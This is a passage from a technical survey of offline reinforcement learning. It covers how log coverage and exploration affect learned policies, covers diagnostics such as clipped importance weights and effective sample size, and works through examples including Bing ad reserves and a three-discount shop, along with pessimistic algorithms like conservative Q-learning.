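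The same robots appear in D4RL, an older benchmark whose policies vary their actions at every step. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, conservative Q-learning beat the policy that collected the data by 64 points for a walking robot in D4RL, but by only 14 in NeoRL. For a hopping robot, it gained 55 points in D4RL and 23 in NeoRL. The gain was smaller on NeoRL's cautious data in 10 of the 12 combinations of four methods and three robots. Qin and colleagues took the D4RL figures from earlier papers, and the collecting policies weren't identical, so the cautious data may not explain the whole difference.

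Five of the seven methods improved when the log grew from 100 recorded sequences to 1,000 of the same kind, but only three improved further when it grew to 10,000.

*NeoRL-2* (Gao, Tu and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor published three years later, collected all its data with deterministic policies. Its simulated tasks included insulin dosing, water flow in a long pipe and control of a fusion reactor. In one task, an ordinary industrial feedback controller produced the data. Most logs held 100,000 training records, but the fusion log held only 2,000 because real fusion experiments are expensive. On most tasks, the best current algorithms didn't clearly beat the policy that had collected the data. Narrow data may be part of the reason, but so may the tasks' delayed effects, outside disturbances and safety limits.

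Scores on both benchmarks have since improved. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), the best method scored 30.7 on NeoRL's weakest log for the hopping robot, where conservative Q-learning scored 16.0. A method from *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) came first on four of the seven NeoRL-2 datasets. These results compare algorithms on fixed logs, so they don't measure how much better the same algorithms would have done with more varied data.

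In *General Flexible f-divergence for Challenging Offline RL Datasets*, Wang, Forbes and colleagues (2026) varied how random the collecting policies were and how many policies contributed to each log. Every algorithm they tested could perform much worse when the collecting policies were less random. Standard measures of a log's average reward and variety overlapped heavily between the settings, so two logs could score similarly on these measures and still lead to policies of very different quality.

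### Benchmarks built from exploratory data

In the ExORL project, described in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) had simulated robots explore without any task. One collection method chose actions at random, and eight others sought out unfamiliar situations or practised a variety of skills. Each log contained a million steps. The researchers then calculated the reward each step would have earned on a particular task and trained policies on the result, so a single log could serve several tasks.

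In the main comparison, one log came from a program learning to make a two-legged robot stand, and the other from the same robot exploring freely. The researchers trained policies for standing, walking, running and flipping on each log, using TD3, a standard algorithm with no special protection against gaps in the data. Average performance was 106% higher with the exploratory log. The comparison somewhat favours exploration, because the standing program had never attempted three of the four tasks. Task-directed data also worked well for the task it was collected for, particularly with an algorithm that stays close to the recorded actions.

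A company usually can't replace its whole log with exploration, so the results for mixed data are more relevant to practice. The researchers kept the log at a million steps and replaced part of the task-directed data with exploratory data. On new tasks, TD3 did nearly as well with 25% exploratory data as with 100%. On the original task, a fairly small amount of exploratory data was enough for TD3 to match the more cautious algorithm trained on task-directed data alone. Algorithms that stay close to the recorded behaviour benefited much less. These results come from simulated robots that could fall over without consequence, and they don't show that a live service needs close to 25%.

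Policies generally improved as the exploratory logs grew from 100,000 to 10 million steps, although gains on the running task had begun to level off by 10 million. Adding more of the cautious NeoRL logs stopped helping most methods after 1,000 sequences, which would be a million steps at ExORL's sequence length of 1,000 steps. The tasks and algorithms differ too much for an exact comparison, but the results are consistent with extra records helping more when they contain something new.

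*Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) later found a similar pattern when the aim was a wide range of behaviours. The study pretrained a model on five mixtures of random and expert data from a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, then used the model to search for many different and effective ways of moving. Results worsened steadily as expert data replaced random data. The experts had taken only a few good routes, so their data gave the model little variety to learn from.

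The form of the randomness also matters. *120 Minutes and a Laptop* (2026) compares four kinds of random motion for collecting a navigation robot's training data. White noise draws a fresh value at every step, so successive movements tend to cancel out. Pink noise drifts more slowly and carries the robot further. In simulation, pink noise spread evenly over the available range led to the best policies at every amount of data, ahead of pink noise concentrated near the middle. Google's random walk also drifted, changing each setting from its last value, partly for safety.

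### When narrow expert data does better

In other experiments, good behaviour seems to help more than variety. *Expert or not?* (2025) introduces a score for how much the behaviour in a log differs from random, taking into account the actions' value. On D4RL's robot tasks, logs further from random tended to produce better policies across several algorithms.

A much larger experiment, reported in *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), helps to reconcile the two sets of results. The researchers collected data in six simple simulated environments from five sources: a random policy, an expert, a mixture with 80% random data, an expert who acted at random 20% of the time, and the full history of a program as it learned. With five repetitions, this made 150 logs. They trained nine algorithms on each log five times, for a total of 6,750 runs. For each log, they measured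 quality (the average reward) and coverage (the number of distinct pairs of situation and action, relative to the learning program's log).

Which logs worked best depended on the algorithm. Deep Q-networks, which choose the action with the highest estimated value without restriction, needed high coverage. Behaviour cloning needed high-quality logs, on which it matched the best offline algorithms. Algorithms that keep the policy near the recorded behaviour did well if either measure was high or both were moderate. The learning program's own history had good coverage and good quality, and it suited most algorithms. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) similarly reports that deep Q-networks needed coverage even when the data was full of high rewards, while conservative Q-learning learned well from good sequences and gained little from added coverage.

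Narrow expert data is therefore enough when the recorded behaviour is already about as good as needed and the algorithm stays close to it. That is useful for a robot that has to copy a skilled human, but much less useful for a company that wants to improve on its current system, because a perfect copy of that system performs no better. A benchmark score measured against a random policy can hide this, since a policy that only copies an expert will score about 100.

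To outperform the policy that produced its log, an algorithm needs examples of better and worse actions, and it must use the rewards to tell them apart. In *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers collected data using the best possible policy mixed with varying amounts of noise. Cloning reproduced the noisy behaviour. Implicit Q-learning, which gives more weight to recorded actions with better outcomes, filtered out many of the poor actions and beat the policy that had collected the data.

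*Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) points out that completely random data covers the actions very well, but only in situations that a random policy can reach. Suppose a game level requires 20 correct moves in a row, each with two options, and one wrong move ends the attempt. A random player finishes about once in a million attempts, so the log contains almost nothing about the later moves. An expert who moves at random 20% of the time still makes the correct move 90% of the time, because half of the random moves are correct by luck. This player finishes 12% of attempts, and in 10,000 attempts also makes about 135 wrong moves at the final step, so the log contains examples of both correct and wrong moves at every stage.

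Some of the robots in ExORL explored too widely. The eight methods more elaborate than random movement pushed a robot arm into positions outside its workspace, where there was little reward to find. Random movements kept the hand near its starting point and produced better data for reaching a target. On the two-legged robot, however, random movements were much worse than the other methods.

Random data can also be enough by itself if every random attempt passes through the stages that matter. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) describes a program that learned to schedule factory jobs well from randomly built schedules. Even poor random choices produce a complete schedule after the same number of steps, and the reward at each step corresponds exactly to the aim of finishing all the jobs early. In this setting, coverage mattered more than schedule quality. *Scalable Offline Reinforcement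 Learning for Mean Field Games* (2024) also reports a strong link between coverage and performance, in problems with very large numbers of interacting agents. Quality was a weaker predictor there, except for logs that were entirely expert or entirely random.

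## How can a team tell whether its log lacks exploration?

The chiller plants' engineers discovered that their log was too narrow when they built a model whose predictions did not depend on the controls. A team can often spot the problem earlier by comparing the log's propensities with the choices a target policy would make. If the estimate for a target policy is very uncertain, the log may have too few records, or its records may not adequately cover the choices that policy would make. Bottou and colleagues devised a way to measure the two problems separately.

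### Splitting the estimate in two

The team first chooses R, the largest importance weight it will accept. A record with a weight of R or more shows a decision that the target would make far more often than the behaviour policy did. The method sets such weights to zero, which is called clipping. (Many programs cap them at R instead, and use the same name for it.) If w̄ᵢ is the clipped weight of record i, the log gives two averages:

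V̂_c = (1/n) Σᵢ w̄ᵢ · rᵢ

Ŵ = (1/n) Σᵢ w̄ᵢ

V̂_c estimates V_c, the reward the target policy would earn from the decisions the log covers. Ŵ estimates W, the share of the target policy's decisions the log covers. Both results follow from the cancellation in the first section, with the sum now limited to the covered actions.

The log contains almost no information about the remaining share, 1 − W. But if every reward lies between 0 and M, those decisions add at least 0 and at most M(1 − W), so the target's true value V satisfies

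V_c ≤ V ≤ V_c + M(1 − W)

This leads to two confidence intervals, whose names are easy to reverse:

- The outer interval is V̂_c ± ε, where ε is the usual sampling error of an average. If it is wide, the log has too few records, and more data of the same kind will help.
- The inner interval runs from V_c to V_c + M(1 − Ŵ + ξ), where ξ allows for sampling error in Ŵ. If it is wide, the log covers the target poorly, and the team needs to collect different data.

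Together they put V between V̂_c − ε and V̂_c + M(1 − Ŵ + ξ) + ε. Unlike the plain weighted estimate, this range remains valid when some of the target's actions have zero propensity.

### A shop with three discounts

Suppose a shop offers each visitor no discount, 5% off or 10% off, and the reward is 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise. The current policy offers the smaller discount to one visitor in ten and the larger one to one in a million. The target policy would offer the smaller discount to 70% of visitors and the larger one to the other 30%. Visitors buy 20% of the time with the smaller discount and 25% with the larger one, so the target policy's true value is 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.215.

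The weights are 0.7/0.1 = 7 for a 5% offer and 0.3/0.000001 = 300,000 for a 10% offer. With R = 100, the log covers only the 5% offers, so W is 0.7 and V_c is 0.14. ξ is zero because the shop knows both policies exactly. The table gives typical 95% intervals for this log, for a longer one, and for a log from a policy that offers 10% off to one visitor in 20.

| Log | Outer interval | Width of inner interval | Range for the target's value |
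|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 records, current policy | 0.14 ± 0.019 | 0.30 | 0.12 to 0.46 |
| 1,000,000 records, current policy | 0.14 ± 0.002 | 0.30 | 0.14 to 0.44 |
| 10,000 records, more 10% offers | 0.215 ± 0.023 | 0 | 0.19 to 0.24 |

A hundred times as much data from the current policy hardly narrows the range. With more 10% offers, 10,000 records are enough.

The diagnosis depends on R. If the shop set R above 300,000, a log of a million records might contain one 10% offer that counted. If that visitor bought something, the estimate would jump by 0.30. If not, the estimate would stay at 0.14, W would be 1, and the usual formula would give a narrow interval around the wrong value, 0.14 ± 0.002. Bottou and colleagues also give a stricter formula for ε, which adds a term of about 8.6 · M · R/n at the 5% level. Here that term is at least 2.6, and the quantity being estimated can't exceed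 1, so the shop would notice a problem. Bottou and colleagues got consistent results with R equal to the fifth-largest weight in the data, although the theory requires choosing R before looking at the data.

The bound can also be too loose to be useful when rewards are rare. If users click on 0.5% of ads and the log misses 5% of the target's decisions, the inner interval is 0.05 wide, ten times the click rate. Knowing more about the situation can tighten the bound. For example, a search page with no eligible ads can't receive an ad click, so M is zero for that page.

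### The Bing experiment

Bottou and colleagues tried the method on Bing's reserves, the minimum scores that ads needed to appear in the main column of a results page. For each page, the system multiplied all the reserves by a random number

m = exp(−σ²/2 + σz), with z drawn from a standard normal distribution and σ = 0.3

The average multiplier was exactly 1, and 95% of the multipliers were between 0.52 and 1.74. Over five weeks, the researchers collected 22 million result pages. They estimated how many ads, clicks and dollars an average page would have brought if all the reserves had been higher or lower by a given percentage, with the same amount of randomness. To do this, they weighted each page by the probability density of its multiplier under the new distribution divided by its density under the old one.

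The inner intervals widened sharply once the new reserves left the range the multipliers had covered. Revenue estimates were the least certain because a few very competitive searches bring in high prices.

To check the estimates, the researchers ran a second group of pages of the same size, with reserves about 18% lower. The measured results closely matched the predictions, which is good evidence for the method, but only where coverage is good. An 18% cut is about two-thirds of a standard deviation on the logarithmic scale, which leaves an effective sample size of about 65% of the log.

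Randomising slightly increased the number of ads in the main column compared with a control group without randomisation, and this difference was statistically significant. The differences in clicks and revenue were not significant, but revenue varied so much that a small loss could have gone undetected.

The researchers then narrowed the inner intervals without collecting more data. Users see the ads but not the reserves, and a range of multipliers often produces the same page. So the researchers weighted each page by the probability of its set of ads under the new reserves divided by the probability under the old ones. If the old multipliers would produce a page's ads 22% of the time and the new ones 34% of the time, the weight is 34/22, or about 1.5, even if the exact multiplier was unusual. This let them estimate ads and clicks accurately for a wider range of reserves. Revenue needed an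 extra step because the prices of clicked ads also depend on the scores.

The intervals can also guide later data collection. The setting with the highest lower limit has the best guaranteed value. A setting with a high upper limit and a wide inner interval might be better still, so it is a natural candidate for exploration.

### Effective sample size and average weight

Two quicker checks use only the weights. The first is the effective sample size. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019) recommends watching it, based on work on Microsoft's support assistant. Its example is a system with 20 possible actions that takes its preferred action 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the 20 at random. The preferred action has a propensity of 0.905 and each of the others 0.005. If a new policy chooses differently in half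 of all situations, the mean squared weight is 0.5/0.905 + 0.5/0.005, or about 100, so the effective sample size is about 1% of the log.

*Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) evaluates reserve prices for a marketplace and checks, as a condition for launch, whether the weights rest on enough observations. If they don't, it doesn't allow a direct claim that a policy is ready.

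The other check is the average weight, which should be close to 1 for any target policy. The two checks fail in different cases, as the shop's original policy shows:

| Shop's log | Effective sample size | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 records, no 10% offers | 1,000 | 0.7 |
| 1,000,000 records, one 10% offer | 11 | 1.0 |

In the shorter log, nearly a third of the target's decisions are missing, but a team can see this only from the average weight, because the effective sample size of 1,000 looks healthy. In the longer log, a single visitor happens to supply the missing 0.3. This makes the average weight perfect but leaves the estimate fragile, which shows only in the effective sample size.

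Real logs can have the same problems on a much larger scale. Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, published a log of more than 100 million Criteo banner ads, each showing between one and six products. Criteo's system randomised heavily and gave every possible banner a positive probability, so in theory the log covered any target policy. The researchers calculated the average weight for a policy that chose products uniformly at random. It was 0.98 for banners with one product, 0.37 for five and 0.51 for six, and the 99% confidence intervals for these averages excluded the expected value of 1. The missing weight belonged to banners so unlikely that they almost never appeared. One six-product banner that did appear had a probability of about one in 2 quadrillion.

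Some analysts correct for a low average weight by self-normalising, which means dividing the total weighted reward by the total weight instead of by the number of records. For the shop's shorter log, this gives 0.14/0.7 = 0.20, which in effect assumes that visitors offered 10% off would buy as often as those offered 5%. Bottou and colleagues warn that self-normalising gives wrong results when the log explores some situations poorly. For Criteo's five-product banners, the plain estimate for the random policy was 59 clicks per 10,000 ads and the self-normalised estimate was 157. Lefortier and colleagues therefore limited their comparison of learning methods to banners with one product.

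A good average weight on one part of a log doesn't guarantee a stable estimate on another. *Imitation-Regularized Offline Learning* (2019) reanalysed the Criteo data and estimated the random policy's result as 44.7 ± 2.1 on one part of the log and 52.6 ± 18.7 on another. A single record with a weight of 49,000 caused the difference.

### Counting the decisions that are missing

If the log stores the probability of every available action, not only the chosen one, a team can measure the share of missing decisions directly. For each situation, it adds up the target policy's probabilities for actions whose propensity was below some threshold, such as 0.001, then averages these totals across situations. For the shop, the result is 30%, regardless of the log's size or which visitors received an offer.

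Plain weighting leaves out the rewards of actions that the behaviour policy never takes. Doubly robust estimators combine weighting with a reward model and use the model's predictions for those missing rewards. According to *DOLCE* (2025), the bias of these estimators therefore depends on the model's errors for the actions never taken.

The count may wrongly indicate a lack of exploration when different actions lead to the same result, as many of Bing's multipliers did. It can also miss a gap, because it covers only the situations in the log. If a shop has recorded only returning customers, the count doesn't measure how well the log would support a policy for new ones.

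### Errors in the propensities

All these checks rely on the propensities. If an action had a true probability of 0.002 but the log records 0.001, every record of it counts double. Li, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines*, describe verifying the propensities as one of the most critical steps in their work on a commercial search engine. They suggest three checks:

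- Store the seed of the random number generator with each decision, then repeat the draw and confirm that it gives the recorded action.
- Compare how often an action appears with how often its recorded propensities predict. An item with a propensity of 0.0125 should appear about 125 times in 10,000 records.
- Pick an action with propensity p. Average 1/p over the records where the system chose it and 1/(1 − p) over those where it didn't, all in a single average. The result should be about 2, since p · (1/p) + (1 − p) · 1/(1 − p) = 2.

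Li and colleagues note that the two statistical tests find only some faults. Suppose the news and sport website records a propensity of 0.5 for every choice, but a bug makes it show news to 90% of morning visitors and 10% of evening visitors. Over the whole day, news appears half the time, as expected. Every record contributes 1/0.5 = 2 to the last test, so the site passes that too. But the weights for morning news are 1.8 times as large as they should be. Checking the morning and evening counts separately would reveal the bug.

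Microsoft's support assistant had a fault of this kind. It set its random seed from an ID that was supposed to be unique, so that a user who repeated a question would get the same answer. Then the ID started arriving empty for a large share of the data, and the offline estimates no longer matched the live results. Repeating the draws would probably not have exposed the fault, because each action was still consistent with its seed. Karampatziakis and colleagues have since added statistical tests like those of Li and colleagues. They also warn against letting other software override the policy's choice after the draw, because that makes the correct propensity much harder to work out.

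Some systems never recorded propensities, so analysts have to estimate them or the weights. *Beyond IPS* (2026) runs each candidate policy on logged situations and trains a classifier to predict which policy produced each ad display. The classifier's probabilities give the weights, which the method clips at 100. But a classifier can use only the information it receives, and *Imitation-Regularized Offline Learning* found that the published features of the Criteo data couldn't fully reproduce the policy that had chosen the ads. If the missing information also affects clicks, estimated weights will leave some confounding in the result.

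### Why accurate predictions on the log are not enough

Engineers usually test a reward model on records they kept out of training. But those records come from the same behaviour policy, so they have the same gaps. The average squared error on such a test is

average over situations x of Σₐ b(a|x) · (prediction(x,a) − reward)²

An action with b(a|x) = 0 adds nothing to this sum, however bad the model's prediction for it is. The news and sport website's first model was exactly right about both logged choices and still recommended the wrong policy. The chiller team's sensitivity tests avoided this problem by comparing the model with engineers' knowledge instead of the log.

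A narrow confidence interval around a reward model's estimate doesn't show that the estimate is accurate. In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) used about 10,000 records from ZOZOTOWN's log to estimate the click rate of a policy whose measured rate was 0.420%. The reward model gave a 95% interval from 0.438% to 0.474%, which excludes the measured rate. Weighted estimates had intervals about 20 times as wide, but they included it. In simulated data, the model had the narrowest interval and the largest error, and the error didn't shrink when the researchers increased the log from 500 to 50,000 records. The simulated logs contained every action, so the error came from the model's form, and Lee and colleagues say that a richer model could reduce it. When actions are missing from a log, a team can't use that log to check whether a richer model predicts their rewards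 more accurately.

### Checks for sequences of decisions

The weights multiply from step to step, so a log can fail these checks after only two decisions. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied drug treatment for 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea, with one decision in the acute phase and another at discharge. The effective sample size was 0.21% of the data, or about 94 patients, and Rhee ruled out weighting.

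When weighting fails, researchers often turn to models, which need coverage checks of their own. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes three:

- Classifier: simulate the target policy in a model of the environment, then train a classifier at each step to distinguish its situations and actions from those in the log. If the classifier does little better than chance, coverage is good. But the model of the environment usually comes from the same log, so the simulation may be wrong exactly where data is scarce.
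- Leverage scores: measure how unusual a combination of features is compared with the log. In the straight-line example from the second section, the score is (1 + k²)/n for a setting k standard deviations from the mean. A score says nothing about influences that the features leave out.
- Heat maps: plot how often the log and the target reach each region. Dark gaps in the log are easy to see, but a flat map can show only a few dimensions at a time.

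A simpler measure, from the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is the average distance from a proposed action to the five nearest actions in the log. According to the textbook, real systems should also take the situation into account. For example, the log of the hotel that raises its price with demand contains many nights at $150, so that price looks well covered, but none of those nights were quiet.

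A team can also train two value estimators and check where their estimates differ, since the gap tends to widen where data is scarce. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses this gap to choose among treatments that a language model proposes. It sets a threshold from the gap on treatments that doctors gave, and prefers proposals below it. The study uses the gap only to rank options, not as a probability of harm. Both estimators learn from the same targets, so both can be wrong even when the gap is small.

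Very high predicted values are another warning sign. In the stroke study, the learned policies' own Q-values were 5 to 131 times as high as estimates from fitted Q-evaluation, a method that trains a separate Q-function to evaluate a fixed policy. Fitted Q-evaluation still put the learned policy slightly ahead of the doctors (+0.0069, p = 0.048). When Rhee removed the part of each patient's outcome that could be predicted from their condition before treatment, the advantage fell to +0.0033 and was no longer statistically significant. Some of that drop may be a real treatment effect that the adjustment removed, but in Rhee's tests the adjustment removed only about a quarter of a real effect, and here the advantage fell by about half.

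Different estimators can share a mistake like this one. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) therefore advises treating agreement between them as a diagnostic and still examining their shared assumptions.

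## Can better algorithms make up for data that was never collected?

When the checks in the last section show that a log covers a target policy poorly, the direct remedy is to collect different data. That takes time, and some users get worse decisions in the meantime, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more safely from existing logs. Most of their algorithms keep the learned policy away from actions the log covers poorly. This prevents many bad choices, but it adds no information about what those actions would have earned.

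### Pessimism

A learner that picks the action with the highest average reward is easily misled by actions with few records. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, prove that this can happen even when the best action makes up at least 90% of the log. With rewards between 0 and 1, for every log size from 500 records up, there are such problems where the learner's choice earns almost 0.3 less on average than the best action.

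Their remedy is to subtract a penalty that shrinks as records accumulate. If A is the number of actions, N(a) the number of records of action a, and δ the accepted chance of error, then

score(a) = average reward of a − √(ln(2A/δ) / (2N(a)))

An action with no records gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1. The table shows the rule applied to four settings and 10,000 records, with δ = 0.05.

| Setting | Records | Average reward | Penalty | Score |
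|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 9,599 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Second | 400 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Third | 1 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.59 |
| Fourth | 0 | none | 1.00 | −1.00 |

The third setting has the highest plain average because of a single lucky record. The second has the highest pessimistic score and is probably a real improvement on the incumbent.

The guarantee follows in three steps. Write r(a) for the true reward of a, r̂(a) for its average in the log and b(a) for its penalty, and suppose that every average is within its penalty of the truth. If â is the setting with the highest score, then for any other setting a

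r(â) ≥ r̂(â) − b(â) ≥ r̂(a) − b(a) ≥ r(a) − 2b(a)

The chosen setting is therefore at most 2b(a) worse than any setting a. This bound is 0.03 for the incumbent and 0.16 for the second setting. For the fourth it is 2, which is uninformative because no reward exceeds 1. In general, the learned policy is at most slightly worse than the best policy that the log covers well, which may not be the best overall.

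Pessimism isn't always the best way to use a log. If there is only one situation and the best action makes up more than half the records, the chance of error from picking the most common action falls exponentially as the log grows. The pessimistic rule's error bound shrinks only with the inverse square root of the log's size. But picking the most common action fails completely when the best action is in the minority, and Rashidinejad and colleagues show that no single size of penalty is ideal in both cases. With two or more situations, the pessimistic rule comes close to the best possible accuracy at every level of coverage.

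Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the idea to sequences. Their algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step h, it estimates the reward of an action plus the value of the situation that follows, and subtracts a penalty Γ_h(s,a) for the uncertainty of that estimate. If the penalties are large enough to cover the estimation errors, the learned policy's total reward falls short of the best policy's by at most

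2 · Σ_h E_π*[Γ_h(s_h, a_h)]

The average E_π* runs over the situations and actions that the best policy would produce, so gaps elsewhere in the log don't matter. The theorem assumes nothing about coverage, so the bound still holds if the log lacks those situations and actions, but it is then too large to be useful.

Later work has reduced the penalties. For a task with H steps and rewards from 0 to 1 at each step, a simple penalty for an action with n records is proportional to H/√n. Yin and colleagues describe a version whose main term uses the standard deviation of the outcomes instead of H. If a task has 20 steps and that standard deviation is 2, the penalty is a tenth as large. Reducing the simple penalty that much would take 100 times as many records.

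For single decisions, Swaminathan and Joachims penalise the whole policy by adding λ√(variance/n) to its estimated loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty and the variance is that of the weighted losses. A policy that differs greatly from the logging policy has highly variable weights, so it gets a large penalty. They also fix the flaw described in the first section, where a policy that avoided every logged action got a perfect score. They subtract the largest possible loss from every recorded loss, so a missing decision counts as the worst outcome.

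### Conservative Q-learning

Counting records works for a short list of situations and actions. With a neural network, no situation may ever repeat exactly. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid counting by changing what the network minimises during training:

α · average over situations of [ln Σₐ exp Q(s,a) − average Q of the logged actions]

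\+ ½ · average over records of (Q(s,a) − target)²

- The squared error is ordinary Q-learning. The target is the logged reward plus the discounted value of the next situation.
- The logarithm is a smooth version of the highest Q-value in a situation. Minimising it lowers whichever values are highest, including those of actions that nobody took.
- The subtracted average raises the values of the actions in the log, so that they don't fall with the rest.
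- The number α sets the strength of the penalty relative to the squared error.

The penalty pushes an action's Q-value down with a force of α(p − q), where p is exp Q(s,a) divided by the sum of exp Q(s,a) over all actions, and q is the action's share of the log. Suppose the log contains only one action, with a Q-value of 3, and the network gives an untried action a value of 5. For the untried action, p is e⁵/(e³ + e⁵) = 0.88 and q is zero, so the penalty lowers its value with a force of 0.88α and raises the logged action's value with the same force. When the untried action's value has fallen to 0, the force is only 0.05α, but it never disappears, and the log has no record of the untried action that could push its value back up.

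*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives a small example where the untried action is the right one. An engine has low or high mileage, and its owner can keep or replace it. The log contains 40 records of each combination except replacement at high mileage, which was never tried. Replacing the engine at high mileage is worth 4.31, and keeping it is worth 4.08. Conservative Q-learning values replacement at −2.78 and keeping at 2.00, so it wrongly keeps the engine. Ordinary Q-iteration, which has no penalty, leaves the untried action at its default value of 0 and makes the same mistake by a smaller margin.

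Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the method doesn't overestimate the average value of the learned policy, although it can overestimate individual actions. They also show that one version is equivalent to maximising the policy's return in a model built from the log, minus a penalty proportional to

Σₐ π(a|s) · (π(a|s)/b(a|s) − 1)

where b is the behaviour policy. This sum is the mean squared importance weight minus 1, so conservative Q-learning discourages the same distant policies that weighting can't evaluate.

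In practice the penalty is often too strong. Levine and colleagues say the method tends to underestimate values too much. In a pricing simulation, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* tried α from 5 down to 0.1 and settled on 0.1, because larger settings made the learned policy copy the logged action in most situations.

### Copying the incumbent where data is scarce

Another approach starts from the incumbent policy and changes it only where the log has enough data. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) sets a minimum number of records for each pair of situation and action. If a pair has fewer records, the new policy keeps the incumbent's probability for that action. It gives all the remaining probability to the best action that has enough records.

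Suppose the incumbent policy chooses actions A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and C keeps its probability because it has too few records. If B has a higher estimated value than A, the new policy chooses B with probability 0.9 and C with 0.1. But if the incumbent always chooses A, the other actions have no records and keep their probability of zero, so the new policy is identical to the old one.

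Laroche and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the new policy is at most slightly worse than the incumbent. Even for a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves and a discount factor of 0.95, limiting the error term in the proof to a tenth of the largest possible return takes about 33 million records for each pair of square and move at 95% confidence. The researchers instead tune the minimum count. In tests on many randomly generated logs, their method beat earlier ones both on average and in its worst runs.

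A looser variant can lower the probability of a poorly covered action but not raise it. It loses the guarantee, yet in the experiments it was even safer and usually performed better. Laroche and colleagues suggest that the strict version may be better when a team retrains repeatedly on new logs. The strict version keeps choosing C a tenth of the time, which adds records of C to the next log, whereas the looser one may drop C for good. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the sharp cut-off with a rule that allows small changes to poorly covered actions.

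### When some actions are missing altogether

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three responses to actions with zero propensity. The shop from the last section can illustrate them. Under its target policy, 70% of visitors are offered 5% off, the other 30% are offered 10% off, and 21.5% of all visitors would buy. Suppose the log contains no 10% offers.

- **Restrict the actions.** The shop removes 10% offers and gives everyone 5% off. The log supports an accurate estimate for this policy, which sells to 20% of visitors. But the shop can then never offer 10% off, which would sell to 25%. The method also has to recompute the old policy's probabilities for every new decision, and after several rounds of learning those of every earlier policy too.
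- **Predict the missing rewards.** The shop adds a model's prediction for the missing offers, so the estimate becomes 0.14 + 0.3 × prediction. A prediction of 0.25 gives the correct 0.215, but a prediction of 0.40 gives 0.26, and no record in the log could expose the error.
- **Restrict the policies.** The shop considers only policies that make at most, say, 5% of their decisions outside the log, which it can check from the average weight. This keeps the last section's inner interval to a width of about 0.05.

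Sachdeva and colleagues found the last response particularly effective because it produced good policies and needed little computation. It can also improve the next log. If the shop deployed a policy that offered 10% off to 5% of its visitors, the shop would start to collect the missing records.

### Can these methods find a good action that nobody has tried?

The main objection to all these methods is that they prevent bad choices but don't discover good new ones. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* says that pessimistic policies avoid uninformative regions even where the true value might be high. In the table of four settings, the fourth keeps its score of −1 even if using it would earn 0.9.

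The objection is weaker for actions that are rare but not absent. The pessimistic rule chose the second setting even though that setting made up only 4% of the log. When decisions come in sequences, a learner can also combine parts of different records into a route that nobody has followed from start to finish. Kumar and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in mazes, using logs that contained useful pieces of routes. On a scale where an expert scores about 100, behaviour cloning scored 0 in a medium maze and conservative Q-learning scored 61. In a large maze, conservative Q-learning scored only about 16.

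Even these gains can disappear when the existing policy is already good. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (the 2026 edition) compared seven methods on a simulated shop with 30 perishable items, 20 periods, ten possible prices and changing demand. Each method learned from 500 selling seasons under a fairly good pricing rule that chose a random price 15% of the time. The table gives five of the results.

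| Method | Share of the best possible return |
|---|---|
| Imitation conditioned on a high return | 97.0% |
| Behaviour cloning | 96.8% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 92.6% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 91.8% |
| Q-iteration without protection | 24.7% |

Protection against gaps in the log clearly helped compared with unprotected Q-iteration, although the survey deliberately left a standard stabilising technique out of that method. But conservative Q-learning did worse than cloning, which simply copies the old rule. The top method learns which actions preceded high returns and imitates those, and its lead over cloning is within the margin of error. This is one simulation with an incumbent that left little room for improvement, so it doesn't rank the algorithms in general. Its results do agree with those on NeoRL's cautious logs, where most methods also struggled to beat cloning. Newer algorithms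 score higher on that benchmark, but they still can't distinguish between two environments that produce the same log, the problem described in the second section.

### Variation that is already in old logs

A log may contain more variation than its owner realises, because engineers have changed the policy over time. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl et al., 2010) points out that if a policy always chose action a on one day and action b on the next, with equal traffic, the combined data resemble a log from a policy that chose between a and b at random with equal probability. The paper's method estimates each action's propensity from its frequency in similar situations over the whole period, and raises very small propensities to a minimum value to limit the importance weights.

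The method was tested on a month of data from an advertising company, with 35 million page visits for training and 19 million for testing. The learned policy had an estimated click rate of 1.93%, against 1.54% for a random choice among ads that had appeared on the same page. A conventional model that could choose any ad had an estimated click rate of zero because it made implausible choices. The system that produced the log had a click rate of 2.13%, so the experiment doesn't show an improvement over it, although the figures aren't directly comparable because the method deliberately underestimates the click rates of new policies.

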